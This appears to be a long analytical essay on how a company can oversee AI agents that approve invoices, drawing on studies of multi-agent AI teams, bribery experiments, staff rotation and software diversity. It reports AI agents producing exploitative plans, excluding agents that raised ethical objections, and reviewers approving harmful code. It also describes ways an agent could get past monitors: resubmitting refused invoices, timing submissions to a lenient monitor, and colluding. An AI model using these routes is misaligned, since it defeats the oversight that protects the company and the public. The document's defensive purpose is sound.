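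Ten of the tasks used a simulated consulting firm. Agents with roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern emailed each other and produced a proposal for a client. The researchers based each scenario on an enforcement action by a US federal agency, for conduct such as discriminatory lending or cheating on emissions tests. A language model graded the proposals on business value and on how well they followed Anthropic's constitution, the published principles that the company uses in training its Claude models.

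In the remaining two tasks, a project manager and several coders wrote software. One program recommended news articles, and its ethics score depended on how much misinformation it recommended. The other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, and its ethics score depended on how many cases it missed.

The main experiments used Claude Opus 4.1, with 15 runs of each consulting scenario and 50 of each software task. The researchers repeated the experiments with Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic had tested specifically for safety when acting as an agent. The table gives the team's average score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

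| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting (10 scenarios) | +0.550 | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| News recommendation | +0.087 | −0.142 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | −0.007 |

One consulting client was a bank that wanted more profit from consumer loans and had noticed that poorer borrowers paid the most in fees. The single agent refused to target them and proposed a different strategy. The team proposed using low-income zip codes to find customers and offering them repeated refinancing, with paperwork to defend the practice to regulators. Shen and colleagues report in a summary of the same title on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog that the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics on this task, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35.

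Refusals account for about 22% of the gap in ethics scores, because a refusal earns a perfect score and single agents refused more often. Across the consulting tasks, the gap was 2.92 points on the original scale of 1 to 7, and 2.27 after the researchers removed every refusal. Human raters, who judged 74 of the proposals without knowing which kind of system had written them, also scored the single agent's proposals higher, at 0.72 versus 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

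Some agents in the consulting teams raised ethical concerns. Other agents ignored their emails and then left those agents out of later ones, so the agent writing the final proposal was less likely to refuse. In the software teams, coders needed another coder's approval, but the reviewers tended to run existing tests and approve. In one run, a coder devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second coder to approve it. The second coder had written a more balanced program, yet approved the strategy without mentioning the difference.

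The consulting results probably overstate the danger for the invoice company, because an objecting consultant had no veto and the others could carry on without it. At the invoice company, a monitor that objects to an invoice withholds its approval, and the payment stops. Saltzer and Schroeder call this a fail-safe default, meaning that the system denies access unless it finds a reason to permit it. The software results are more worrying, because those teams did have an approval step and still scored worse on ethics. Shen and colleagues also found that simple review-based interventions did not close the gap.

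The company also cannot count on a better model to solve the problem. Opus 4.5 almost removed the ethics gap in the consulting and sepsis tasks, but in the news task it raised the scores of single agents and teams equally, by about 0.21, so the gap did not change. The gap also varies between developers. The researchers found no comparable gap with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, although its single agents scored poorly on ethics to begin with. Rearranging the team made little difference. Across 90 versions of the consulting firm, the share of agents told to ignore ethics mattered much more than whether the firm had a hierarchy.

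These findings are in tension with Laffont and Martimort's argument for giving each supervisor only part of the information. In the AI teams, agents with narrow tasks tended to drop any constraint that nobody had written into their part. The company can reduce this tension by giving the monitors different records but telling both that it pays only for goods that arrived, at the agreed price. If the monitor that reads delivery notes is told only to check that dates and quantities match, it may approve an obviously forged note that passes this check.

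## Requiring two approvals

A second approval is only useful if the approver could recognise a bad request and would refuse it. The US rule for nuclear weapons addresses the first condition by requiring at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, each able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised step in the task. A guard who does not know the maintenance procedure therefore cannot serve as a technician's second person. In a Minuteman missile launch centre, two officers turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to turn both.

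An office approver usually reviews a request on a screen after it is made, with only the documents that someone chose to attach. A monitor at the invoice company that reads only the agent's summary cannot detect a forged delivery note, so it would not count as a second person under the nuclear two-person rule.

AC-3(2), NIST's dual authorisation control, is much looser. As reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, it requires two authorised individuals to approve certain commands or actions, chosen by the organisation. It does not specify whether the second approver sees the first one's verdict or what happens if they disagree.

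### Which actions, and how many approvals

Tenable's *AU-9(5) Dual Authorization* describes a related control, which requires two approvals for moving or deleting audit records. Deleting a record can hide many other wrongs, and the same reasoning applies to several rare actions at the invoice company, such as adding a supplier, changing a supplier's bank account or raising a monitor's threshold. The company might also require two approvals for payments above a certain amount. It should apply that limit to each supplier's monthly total, or someone could avoid the second approval on a $50,000 payment by splitting it into ten invoices for $5,000.

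Emergencies need separate treatment. An earlier wording, in Tenable's *AC-3(2)*, exempts cases where public or environmental safety requires an immediate response. Under the current wording, organisations are only expected to consider the risk of delay. Paying an invoice is rarely that urgent, but stopping a payment can be, so the company should require two approvals to release money and only one to freeze it.

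Requiring both monitors to approve also delays more honest invoices. Suppose that the monitors' errors are independent, and that each monitor misses 10% of false invoices and flags 2% of honest ones.

| Rule | False invoices paid | Honest invoices held up |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 10% | 2% |
| Both must approve | 1% | 3.96% |
| Either approval is enough | 19% | 0.04% |

With 10,000 honest invoices a month, the stricter rule holds up 396 instead of 200, and someone has to deal with them. (Correlated errors would also raise the 1% figure, as the earlier arithmetic showed.)

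A company can also loosen the rule by accident if it lets the agent resubmit refused invoices. If a monitor's answers vary so that it approves a particular false invoice one time in five, five submissions give that invoice a 67% chance of getting past the monitor. A refusal should therefore stand until someone supplies new evidence about the invoice.

### Two officials and one bribe

The case for two approvals also assumes that a pair of people is harder to corrupt than one person. Schikora (2011) tested this in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, with 192 participants in Munich who played a bribery game for real money. A briber could send an official up to 12 units, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted could then do the briber a favour worth 16 units. The favour cost the official 4 units and the public 24. The public's loss fell on other participants or reduced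 a donation to a medical charity. The players stayed together for ten rounds, so an official who did the favour could hope for another bribe.

In some sessions, two officials decided jointly. Each first chose privately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could chat for a minute, after which either could veto the deal. Pairs completed far more corrupt deals than single officials did, even though two independent officials, each willing 25% of the time, would both agree only about 6% of the time.

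| Who decided | Deals completed | Both in favour at first | Initial disagreements that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One official | 25% | – | – |
| Two, each receiving the full bribe | 47% | 24% | 73% |
| Two, sharing the bribe | 42% | 22% | 53% |

If the officials' first private choices had been final, pairs would have completed slightly fewer deals than single officials. The increase came from letting pairs reconsider, although officials who knew their first choice was final might have chosen differently. Even 24% is well above 6%, probably in part because both officials were responding to the same bribe.

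Schikora also classified 132 statements from the chats. Only about 12% mentioned the harm to others. An argument for continuing the bribes followed in more than three-quarters of the situations where someone raised the harm, and 82% of those situations ended in a completed deal.

It is less clear that the chat itself caused the harm. *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018) found no significant effect of communication between two bribe-takers. This student seminar paper is weak evidence, but seeing a partner's choice may be enough to change someone's mind without discussion.

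Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, found that adding a second person on the briber's side made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated. One possible reason for the difference from Schikora's result is that a briber pays first and may get nothing back. A cautious partner therefore has a selfish reason to refuse, whereas Schikora's officials had a selfish reason to continue.

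### Dishonesty in pairs

*The collaborative roots of corruption* (Weisel and Shalvi, 2015) studied a simpler kind of joint dishonesty. Player A rolled a die in private and reported the result. Player B saw this report, then rolled a die in private and reported the result of that roll. If the two reports matched, each player received the reported number in euros. Otherwise, neither received anything.

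Honest pairs would match in 16.7% of rounds, but the 20 pairs in the main condition reported matches in 81.5%. People who played both roles alone reported matches in 55%. When player B received a fixed €1, reported matches fell to about 42%. Fixing player A's pay had nearly the same effect, even though only B could complete a match.

Player B also seemed to take cues from A. In five pairs, A reported a six in every round, and B matched every time. Only five of the other 15 B players matched every time. This suggests that a second approver who sees the first verdict may learn from it what the first approver wants, as well as what the evidence shows.

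The high rate of lying has held up better than some of the finer comparisons. Weisel and Shalvi repeated the equal-pay and fixed-pay conditions in Britain and got similar results, and doubling the stakes made no difference. An independent replication, *The collaborative roots of corruption?* (Wouda, Bijlstra and colleagues, 2017), stressed the importance of context. FORRT's replication database entry, *The collaborative roots of corruption*, lists that replication's outcome as "mixed", based only on the abstract.

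*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) pooled the results of many such experiments. Across 32 versions of the dice game with equal pay, involving 2,716 people, pairs reported matches in 52% of rounds, far above the honest rate but well below the 81.5% in the original experiment. Partners' behaviour was again linked, with 68% of second players always matching if the first player always reported a six, compared with 26% otherwise. However, across all the tasks analysed, whether the partners' pay was aligned made no significant difference.

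A doctoral thesis, *(Dis)honesty in individual and collaborative settings*, also reports that people lie more together than they do alone in equivalent tasks. But Bartoš, in *The Untrustworthy Evidence in Dishonesty Research*, examined 286 test results from 99 articles and estimated a low replication rate for the field. Schikora's result deserves particular caution because it rests on only 28 pairs of officials.

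### Why a second person sometimes helps

Much of the disagreement between these studies probably comes from differences in what the second person stood to gain. Schikora's second official received a bribe, and Weisel and Shalvi's second player usually earned nothing without a match. *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws* (Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues, 2026) instead added a monitor who might detect, report and penalise bribery. In this experiment with 2,506 people in nine countries, bribery fell substantially when the monitor was present.

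The Missouri Office of Administration assumes that two people are much less likely to collude than one is to act alone. The experiments show that this premise can fail when both people gain from the wrongdoing and can influence each other's decisions. They do not refute it in general, because participants did not risk dismissal or prosecution, and a player who suggested cheating did not risk being reported.

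The invoice company would be safer recording each monitor's verdict before either sees the other's. If the monitors disagree, the payment should wait while someone outside the pair reads both sets of reasons. The company should also avoid scoring the monitors on whether they agree or whether the payment goes out.

However, keeping the verdicts separate prevents the second monitor from following up on the first one's suspicions. The evidence for separate verdicts is also inconclusive. On a scale from 0% (honesty) to 100% (the largest possible dishonest gain), Leib and colleagues found an average of 50% for joint decisions, 34% for simultaneous ones and 33% for sequential ones. None of these differences was significant at the 5% level once they controlled for other features of the experiments.

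### The Punjab National Bank fraud

In February 2018, Punjab National Bank, a state-owned Indian bank, told the stock exchanges that it had found fraudulent and unauthorised messages worth about $1.77 billion at one Mumbai branch. Later that month it raised the figure by about $204 million. The messages were letters of undertaking, in which the bank promised to repay other banks that lent money to its customers. The branch sent them over SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions.

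The bank's complaint to India's Central Bureau of Investigation accused a deputy manager and a junior clerk of sending the messages for companies connected to the jewellers Nirav Modi and Mehul Choksi. Investigators allege that, between them, the two employees prepared and authorised the messages without the required credit limits or cash deposits. The deputy manager had worked in the branch's foreign-exchange department from 2010 until he retired in 2017.

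Modi and Choksi have denied wrongdoing. In February 2021, Westminster Magistrates' Court in London ruled on Modi's extradition and found a prima facie case against him, meaning there was enough evidence to put him on trial. The court did not decide whether he was guilty.

The bank lacked a control that compared its SWIFT messages with its ledger. The two systems were not linked, so staff could send an undertaking without entering it in the ledger. The bank then owed money that its accounts did not show. India's central bank blamed dishonest employees and a failure of internal controls. It said it had warned banks about possible misuse of SWIFT at least three times since August 2016.

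According to its complaint, the bank discovered the scheme in January 2018, after the deputy manager had retired. The companies asked for new undertakings, and an official told them to deposit the full amount in cash. They replied that they hadn't had to do this before, but the official could find no record of the earlier transactions. A daily comparison of messages with ledger entries could have revealed the missing entries years earlier, even if everyone who approved the messages was colluding. The invoice company similarly needs to match every payment leaving its bank account with an entry in its ledger, using a process that neither the agent nor the monitors control.

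### When more guards mean less security

Adding more approvers after such a failure can backfire. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies the safety of nuclear weapons, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards at nuclear sites can reduce security. New guards may share the existing guards' weaknesses, or may steal nuclear material themselves. Each guard may also do less because others are also on watch, which Sagan called shirking, and managers may become overconfident and take larger risks.

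One reply is that the effect of adding people depends on how the organisation uses them. Suppose each guard has a 1% chance of being dishonest, independently of the others. If ten guards each have a key that opens the store, the chance that at least one is dishonest is 9.6%. If opening the store takes two guards and the site assigns them at random, the chance that both are dishonest is 0.01%.

The random assignment matters because if a dishonest guard can choose a partner, the site is at risk whenever at least two of the ten guards are dishonest, which has a probability of about 0.4%. The thesis on dishonesty found that dishonest people look for "partners in crime", while honest people often stay with a dishonest partner and share the profit. The agent at the invoice company should therefore have no influence over which monitors receive its invoices.

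In the software teams that Shen and colleagues studied, AI reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the code. To limit this kind of shirking, the company could also require each monitor to record which documents it checked. It could avoid telling a monitor that another one will check the same invoice.

A second monitor can make managers overconfident, leading them to loosen other limits too far. Suppose a company caps automatic payments at $10,000 and has one monitor, which misses 10% of false invoices. Adding a second monitor lowers the miss rate to 3.25%, as in the earlier example of correlated errors, so the company raises the cap to $50,000. The expected loss from a false invoice at the cap then rises from $1,000 to $1,625, even though fewer false invoices get through.

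### When the second approver is a copy

A forgery that one copy of an AI model cannot recognise will probably get past a second copy too. Approvals from two copies therefore fail the nuclear rule's test that each party must be able to detect a wrong step, even though they may look like dual authorisation on paper. In the guard calculation, if there is a 1% chance that the model is disposed to let false invoices through, the chance that both copies are is also about 1%, rather than 0.01%.

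A second copy can still help with errors that vary from one run to the next. For example, two monitors might each miss 10% of false invoices. The first always misses the same tenth, so adding a copy leaves the joint miss rate at 10%. On each run, the second has a 50% chance of missing each invoice in a particular fifth, and it always catches the rest. Adding a copy of this monitor reduces the joint miss rate to 0.2 × 0.5² = 5%. The company can estimate which case applies by running its monitor on the same false invoices several times.

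Keeping the verdicts separate stops one copy from persuading the other, but it does not remove a disposition they share. Letting the copies discuss a disagreement could make matters worse, because the one that refused might give way and the useful refusal would be lost. Schikora's results come from people with money at stake, so they do not show that AI models would give way as often. Still, the company loses little by sending the disagreement to someone else.

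### A human who cannot read everything

A human second approver does not share the model's training and can phone a supplier or ask the warehouse whether the goods arrived. But reading 10,000 invoices a month at two minutes each would take 333 hours. Someone with 40 hours available could read 1,200 of them, or 12%. If this person picked those 1,200 at random, caught 90% of the false invoices among them and approved the rest unread, the check would catch about 11% of all false invoices that reached it, although the log would show a human approval for every payment.

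In the same 40 hours, the human could spend eight minutes on each of 300 requests. The company could reserve these reviews for new suppliers, changed bank accounts, large payments and disagreements between monitors, and record the other payments as approved by AI alone. If the human falls behind, the requests reserved for review should wait instead of going through automatically.

A simple program with fixed rules should select these requests. If the first monitor decides which invoices need human attention and is colluding with the agent, it can keep the false ones away from the human.

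## Rotating agents and monitors

The invoice company's monitors may become less willing to refuse a bad payment the longer they deal with the same agents. Rotation breaks up these relationships, so a party that does a favour today may never get one back. It also exposes each party's work to a successor, who may find what the predecessor hid. At Punjab National Bank, the alleged fraud came to light only after the deputy manager retired.

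A company can get one of these effects without the other. When a bank clerk takes two weeks of leave, a colleague sees the clerk's records, but the clerk's relationships resume afterwards. If the invoice company uses a different monitor for every invoice, no monitor builds a relationship with the agent, but none looks at what earlier monitors approved.

### Bribery between strangers

In 1998 the German federal government ordered regular staff rotation in posts exposed to corruption. Abbink tested the idea in a Bonn laboratory, reporting the results in *Staff Rotation* (1999) and publishing them in 2004 as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*.

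A participant playing a firm could send up to 9 talers, the experiment's currency, to another playing an official, who received three times that amount. The official then chose between two decisions. The honest one gave each of them 36 talers. The corrupt one gave the firm 56 and the official 30, and took 3 from each of the 16 other people in the session. If the official accepted a bribe, there was a 0.3% chance that both players would lose all their earnings. The instructions never mentioned bribery.

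Abbink recruited 54 new participants for a bribery experiment and paired firms with officials at random in each of 30 rounds. In an earlier experiment, 18 pairs had stayed together for all 30 rounds. The average bribe offered was 1.65 talers with random pairing, compared with 2.93 in the fixed pairs, and the share of corrupt decisions was 14.3%, compared with 43.3%. Officials who received an offer were also less likely to reciprocate under random pairing.

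Rotation did not eliminate corruption. Officials still gave up 6 talers to help a firm in about one round in seven, which a selfish official who expected no further bribes would never have done. Some people return a favour even to a stranger. The experiment also left out the costs of rotation, such as training, and real offices cannot guarantee that an official will never recognise a former partner.

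Later experiments support the main result. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that officials in both countries more often took a stranger's bribe without doing anything for it. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed themselves to doing favors in return for bribes. Rotation did not reduce the share of firms offering bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer corrupt decisions.

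In the earlier example, an agent that promised a monitor 80 out of every 100 it gained had reason to pay only if it expected more than five deals. Suppose the agent plans to submit 20 false invoices. With one permanent monitor, paying every time is worth 400 to the agent. If the company instead draws one of ten monitors at random for each invoice, the agent can expect to meet the present monitor only about twice more, and paying is worth about 58. The agent does better by cheating the monitor once and keeping the full 100. A monitor that foresees this has no reason to help.

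Rotating an agent among ten monitors makes collusion harder only if the other nine don't find out when the agent cheats one. If the monitors share a memory, an agent that cheats one of them loses its deals with all ten, and the pool behaves like a single monitor.

### Work that a successor will see

*Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010) studied what happens when loan officers know that someone else will take over their files. It used the internal records of a multinational bank in Argentina, covering 100 loan officers and 1,248 corporate borrowers. Each officer recommended how much to lend to a firm and also rated its risk every month, so a bad rating could reflect poorly on the officer's own lending. The bank recommended moving a firm to a new officer after three years.

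By the start of the third year of a relationship, officers had grown steadily more optimistic than other banks about the same firms. Once the researchers controlled for other banks' ratings, firms that officers rated 2 at the end of the second year were no more likely to default than firms they rated 1, the safest grade. At the end of the third year, with a handover approaching, firms rated 2 were 28 percentage points more likely to default than firms rated 1. Officers' ratings also became better at predicting default where the handover never took place, which suggests that the threat of one was enough. Ratings that a computer produced from the firms' accounts and repayment records showed no such pattern.

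Career concerns help explain the officers' honesty. An officer who downgraded a firm in the third year went on to manage about 15% fewer firms. The damage was two to four times as large if the successor exposed the bad news instead. Suppose an officer considers only these two outcomes. If exposure is twice as damaging as reporting the problem, the officer should report it whenever the successor has more than a 50% chance of finding it. If exposure is four times as damaging, the threshold falls to 25%. Rotation had no effect on the oldest quarter of officers, who probably had less need to prove their ability.

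An AI monitor usually has no career to protect, so knowing that another monitor will replace it may not make it more honest. The replacement can still find what the first monitor missed or hid, if the company asks it to check the earlier work.

The successor must also be able to tell what the predecessor did wrong. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, studied an Indian bank that moved its loan officers after about three years. Its farm loans ran for one year, with nothing due until the end, and the farmers had no financial accounts. If a loan failed after a handover, the bank could not tell whether the first officer had chosen the borrower badly or the second had neglected the loan.

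Loans that officers made in the last six months of their expected term were 10% more likely to default than earlier ones. The figure was 18% for the last three months and 22% for the last month. Loans that should have changed hands but didn't also performed worse, which suggests the cause was careless selection by the outgoing officer rather than the successor's inexperience. But officers nearing the end of their term also lent less often to farmers who had already defaulted at the bank, whose defaults were on record for a successor to see.

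This is another reason for the invoice company to make each monitor record which documents it checked and why it made its decision. If a monitor records only "approved", its successor can find out that the goods never arrived but can't tell whether the earlier monitor ignored the warehouse record or never received it.

### What auditors lose when they rotate

Accounting firms rotate audit partners, the accountants in charge of checking a company's books, because a partner may grow too close to the client's managers and a new one may notice something the old one had stopped questioning. In the United States, the lead partner must leave the audit after five years and stay off it for another five.

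Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, examined the adjustments that auditors in China made to their clients' accounts. Auditors made adjustments more often both in a departing partner's last year and in the successor's first. The rise before the handover resembles the behaviour of the Argentine loan officers. The accountancy body ACCA (2018) reports that the researchers found no evidence that new partners reversed their predecessors' final adjustments, so the extra adjustments were probably not just differences of opinion.

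But a new partner also knows less about the client. *Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality* (Litt, Sharma and colleagues, 2014) found lower reporting quality in the first two years under a new partner than in the last two under the old one, especially at larger clients. For partners outside the four largest audit firms, the decline lasted at least three years.

The largest of these studies found little effect in either direction. *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) used regulators' confidential data on 3,333 US clients and 3,852 changes of partner. Audit quality did not decline over a partner's term, and there was little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved it. One possible reason is that a five-year term is too short for standards to slip.

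Audit firms also tried to limit the disruption. New partners and their teams worked more hours in the first year, while fees fell. At large clients, the incoming partner seems to have shadowed the outgoing one before the handover, which preserves expertise but may pass on the predecessor's assumptions.

Replacing the whole audit firm is a bigger change. In the 431 cases that Gipper and colleagues examined, the new firm was more likely to report serious weaknesses in the client's controls in its first year, and inspectors were more likely to find faults in the new firm's own work. No rotation rule required these switches, and clients in trouble may be more likely to change auditors, so the findings are weak evidence about what compulsory firm rotation would do.

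### Fraud cases with and without rotation

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveys its members about frauds they have investigated. Its latest survey, *Occupational Fraud 2026*, covers 2,402 cases. The victim had a policy of job rotation or mandatory leave in 27% of them.

| | With rotation or mandatory leave | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Median loss | $65,000 | $128,000 |
| Median time before detection | 8 months | 12 months |

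These are correlations, and there are good reasons to doubt that rotation caused the whole difference. All 18 controls in the survey were associated with lower losses. Even employee support programmes, which are not mainly meant to catch fraud, were associated with a 36% lower median loss. Organisations that rotate staff probably also do other things well. They also tend to be larger. Among victim organisations, 32% of those with at least 100 employees had such a policy, compared with 8% of smaller ones.

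The survey includes only frauds that someone discovered, so it cannot show how many frauds rotation prevented. It also combines rotation with leave, although leave only briefly interrupts a relationship. ACFE does list refusing to take holidays as a warning sign, with a median loss of $250,000, which fits the idea that some fraudsters need to stay at their desks.

### When to rotate, whom to move and what to hand over

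When rotation dates are fixed, everyone knows when the scrutiny will come. In Argentina, officers grew more optimistic for about two years, then became candid as the date approached. In India, officers knew which loans a successor would have to deal with. Bhowal and colleagues found that loans passing between officers defaulted more often when the first officer had served a full term than when the bank had moved that officer early. They call this evidence suggestive because they don't know why the bank made the early moves. Random dates would maintain some threat of scrutiny throughout an officer's term, though a weaker one than an officer faces just before a fixed date.

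A predictable rota is a bigger weakness with an AI agent. Suppose one monitor in ten would pass a false invoice. If the company draws monitors at random, the invoice has a 10% chance of reaching that monitor. If the agent knows the rota, it can hold the invoice until that monitor is on duty. The company should draw the monitor only after the agent has submitted the invoice, and keep the same monitor if the agent withdraws and resubmits it.

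Changing monitors for every invoice would be impractical with human staff but is easy with AI models. The main drawback is that each new monitor lacks knowledge of the supplier. If a supplier raises its prices by 2% a month, they rise by 27% in a year, but a monitor that sees only the current and previous invoices will miss this because each increase looks normal. The company can avoid the problem by giving every monitor the supplier's payment history from the ledger.

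The invoice company also needs more than two monitors. If it has only two and both examine every invoice, changing their order leaves the same parties dealing with each other. A pool of ten monitors gives 45 possible pairs.

*Employee and contractor rotation*, guidance from New Zealand's Serious Fraud Office, recommends rotating the people who manage contracts as well as employees in high-risk posts. To check that the control works, an assessor should look at how long people have actually stayed in their positions as well as at the written policy. At the invoice company, the log should show how many invoices each pair of agent and monitor has handled, with monitors identified by model lineage rather than by name.

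Which records to hand over to a new monitor depends on who wrote them. The new monitor needs the invoices, delivery records, verdicts and reasons to check its predecessor's work. Notes in which the predecessor advises it to trust the agent are more dangerous, because they can pass on the predecessor's relationship with the agent. The agent's own memory is also a risk. If it remembers that short invoices from one supplier were always approved, it can try the same thing on every new monitor.

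Old relationships can also resume when staff return to a former post. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* studies China, where audit partners may resume work for a client after two years away, and reports that returning partners tended to treat former clients more favourably. A waiting period for an AI monitor achieves nothing if the company restores its saved memory when the monitor returns.

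### New parties and new names

Replacing one employee with another always brings in a new person, but a company can make several changes to its AI systems that look like rotation and leave much the same agent or monitor in place.

| What the company changes | What this can disrupt | Is it a new party? |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing: another instance takes over | Arrangements that depend on one instance's memory | No, if both instances run the same model |
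| Memory: the company deletes past notes | Debts, threats and habits that depend on past dealings | No, it is the same model without its history |
| Instructions | Behaviour that the old instructions caused | No, though a different person may now control it |
| Model version | Habits that the developer's retraining removed | Usually only in part, because the lineage is often the same |
| Developer | Faults and aims that came from one developer's training | Usually, unless both products use the same base model |

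Changes that leave the same agent or monitor in place can still be useful. For example, deleting its memory may be enough to end an arrangement that depends on remembered favours.

Idowu and colleagues also suggest re-seeding agents, which means giving them a new random starting point. A small program that learns from scratch can behave differently after training with a new seed. For a finished language model, a new seed changes only the random choices it makes while writing an answer, so the re-seeded model is effectively the same agent. Retraining on fresh data can change more, but the company would have to test whether the behaviour it worries about has gone.

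The studies of bribery, lending and auditing all concern people, and Idowu and colleagues recommend rotation for AI by analogy with regulators who rotate their staff. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Keppo and colleagues, in which larger and more varied groups of language-model agents colluded less. That experiment is evidence about the makeup of a group, but not directly about whether changing its members over time reduces collusion.

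A direct test would give the same agent the same false invoices under a fixed monitor and under randomly drawn ones, keeping the systems' memories in some runs and deleting them in others. If random pairing helped only when the systems kept their memories, the company would know that it worked by breaking up a relationship between the agent and its monitor, rather than by reducing the agent's exposure to a monitor already disposed to collude.

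### Drawing monitors from a pool

Suppose half the monitors in a large pool would pass every false invoice and the other half would block them all. An agent submits five false invoices, and the company draws one monitor at random for each. All five get through with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If the company had drawn one monitor and used it for all five, the probability would have been 50%.

If every monitor is a copy of one model, either all of them would collude or none would, so the colluding share cannot be half. If the two cases are equally likely, all five invoices get through half the time, the same as without rotation.

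Most pools would fall between these cases. In the next table, each lineage supplies an equal share of the monitors and has a 50% chance, independent of the others, of being one that colludes.

| Lineages in the pool | All five paid | At least one paid | Average number paid if the company stops the agent at the first refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 27% | 73% | 1.7 |
| 4 | 13% | 87% | 1.3 |
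| 10 | 7% | 93% | 1.1 |
| Very many | 3% | 97% | 1.0 |

With more lineages, the agent is less likely to get all five invoices paid but more likely to get at least one paid. If the company rejects each blocked invoice but lets the agent continue, it pays an average of 2.5 of the five in every row. Rotation saves money here only because the company stops the agent when one monitor blocks an invoice, before the agent reaches the next monitor.

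This makes rotation a poor defence against a single large payment. One false invoice has a 50% chance of getting through in every row, and if it sends $2 million to an account abroad, catching the agent on its next attempt may not recover the money. For such payments, the company would do better to require approval from several lineages at once.

Stopping the agent at every refusal would also be impractical, because even a single monitor in the earlier example flagged 200 honest invoices a month. The company could instead hold each flagged invoice, ask the warehouse whether the goods arrived, and suspend the agent only if they did not.

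## Choosing monitors that fail differently

Requiring approval from several lineages protects a large payment only if those lineages miss different bad invoices. Aircraft and railway engineers faced the same problem with N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from one specification and a voter takes the majority answer. The Airbus A310 ran two programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Swedish State Railways also used two programs around Gothenburg, where signals turned red if the programs disagreed. These designs work best if the separately written programs fail independently.

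### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the project among themselves. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs and compared its results with those of a trusted reference program.

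The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If they had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia and one from Irvine failed together on 325 inputs, where independence predicts about two, so attending the same class cannot explain the result.

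Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer remembered that three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is zero, but forgot that they also do if it is 180 degrees.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment used students, a small task, too little testing and no proper development process. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the UCLA study cited against them had counted identical faults without testing whether failures coincided. Quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also pointed out that 20 programs from a NASA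 project, whose developers had used a method close to UCLA's, did not fail independently either.

Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, pointed out that the missile program combines many conditions with a logical OR, so one true condition hides an error in any of the others. Even unrelated errors in different versions therefore tend to surface on the same inputs, when the other conditions are false. Bishop thought the task might be close to a worst case. But the NASA programs left little room for such masking, and three of them voting together still failed only about four times less often than a single version.

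The 1986 experiment also showed a benefit from diversity. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that groups of three versions deciding by majority were on average ten times as reliable as single versions, though some groups were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

### Why separate work still fails together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already offered an explanation. Imagine all the programs that people might write for a task, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. If two programmers work separately, both of their programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

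P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the joint failure rate expected if failures were independent. The second is the variance in difficulty, which is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, so even programs written in complete isolation will then fail together more often than independent failures would. In the earlier example of easy and hard false invoices, the variance accounts for 2.25 percentage points of the 3.25% that both monitors miss.

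In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, a system that decides by majority needs 17 versions to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, whereas five would be enough if the versions failed independently. On inputs so hard that each voter is wrong more than half the time, adding voters can make a majority vote fail more often. Suppose that each monitor misses 60% of a certain kind of forgery, independently of the others. A majority vote among three monitors lets 65% of these forgeries through, and a vote among five lets 68% through. If every monitor has to approve, three monitors let 22% through and five let 8% through. The invoice company should therefore keep its rule that one refusal stops a payment.

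In 1989 Littlewood and Miller dropped the assumption that everyone finds the same inputs hard. If two ways of developing software have difficulty functions θ₁ and θ₂, then

P(both fail) = E[θ₁]E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂),

and the covariance can be negative. Suppose that half of the false invoices have forged delivery notes and half have inflated prices. One monitor misses 2% of the forgeries and 18% of the inflated prices, and the other does the reverse. Each misses 10% overall, but both miss the same invoice only 0.02 × 0.18 = 0.36% of the time, compared with 1% under independence. Two monitors of the first kind would both miss 1.64%.

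Bishop describes two reactor-protection programs whose faults affected the same one-digit output. One program erred only by giving a 1 and the other only by giving a 0, so these faults never made both programs wrong at once.

### Errors that language models share

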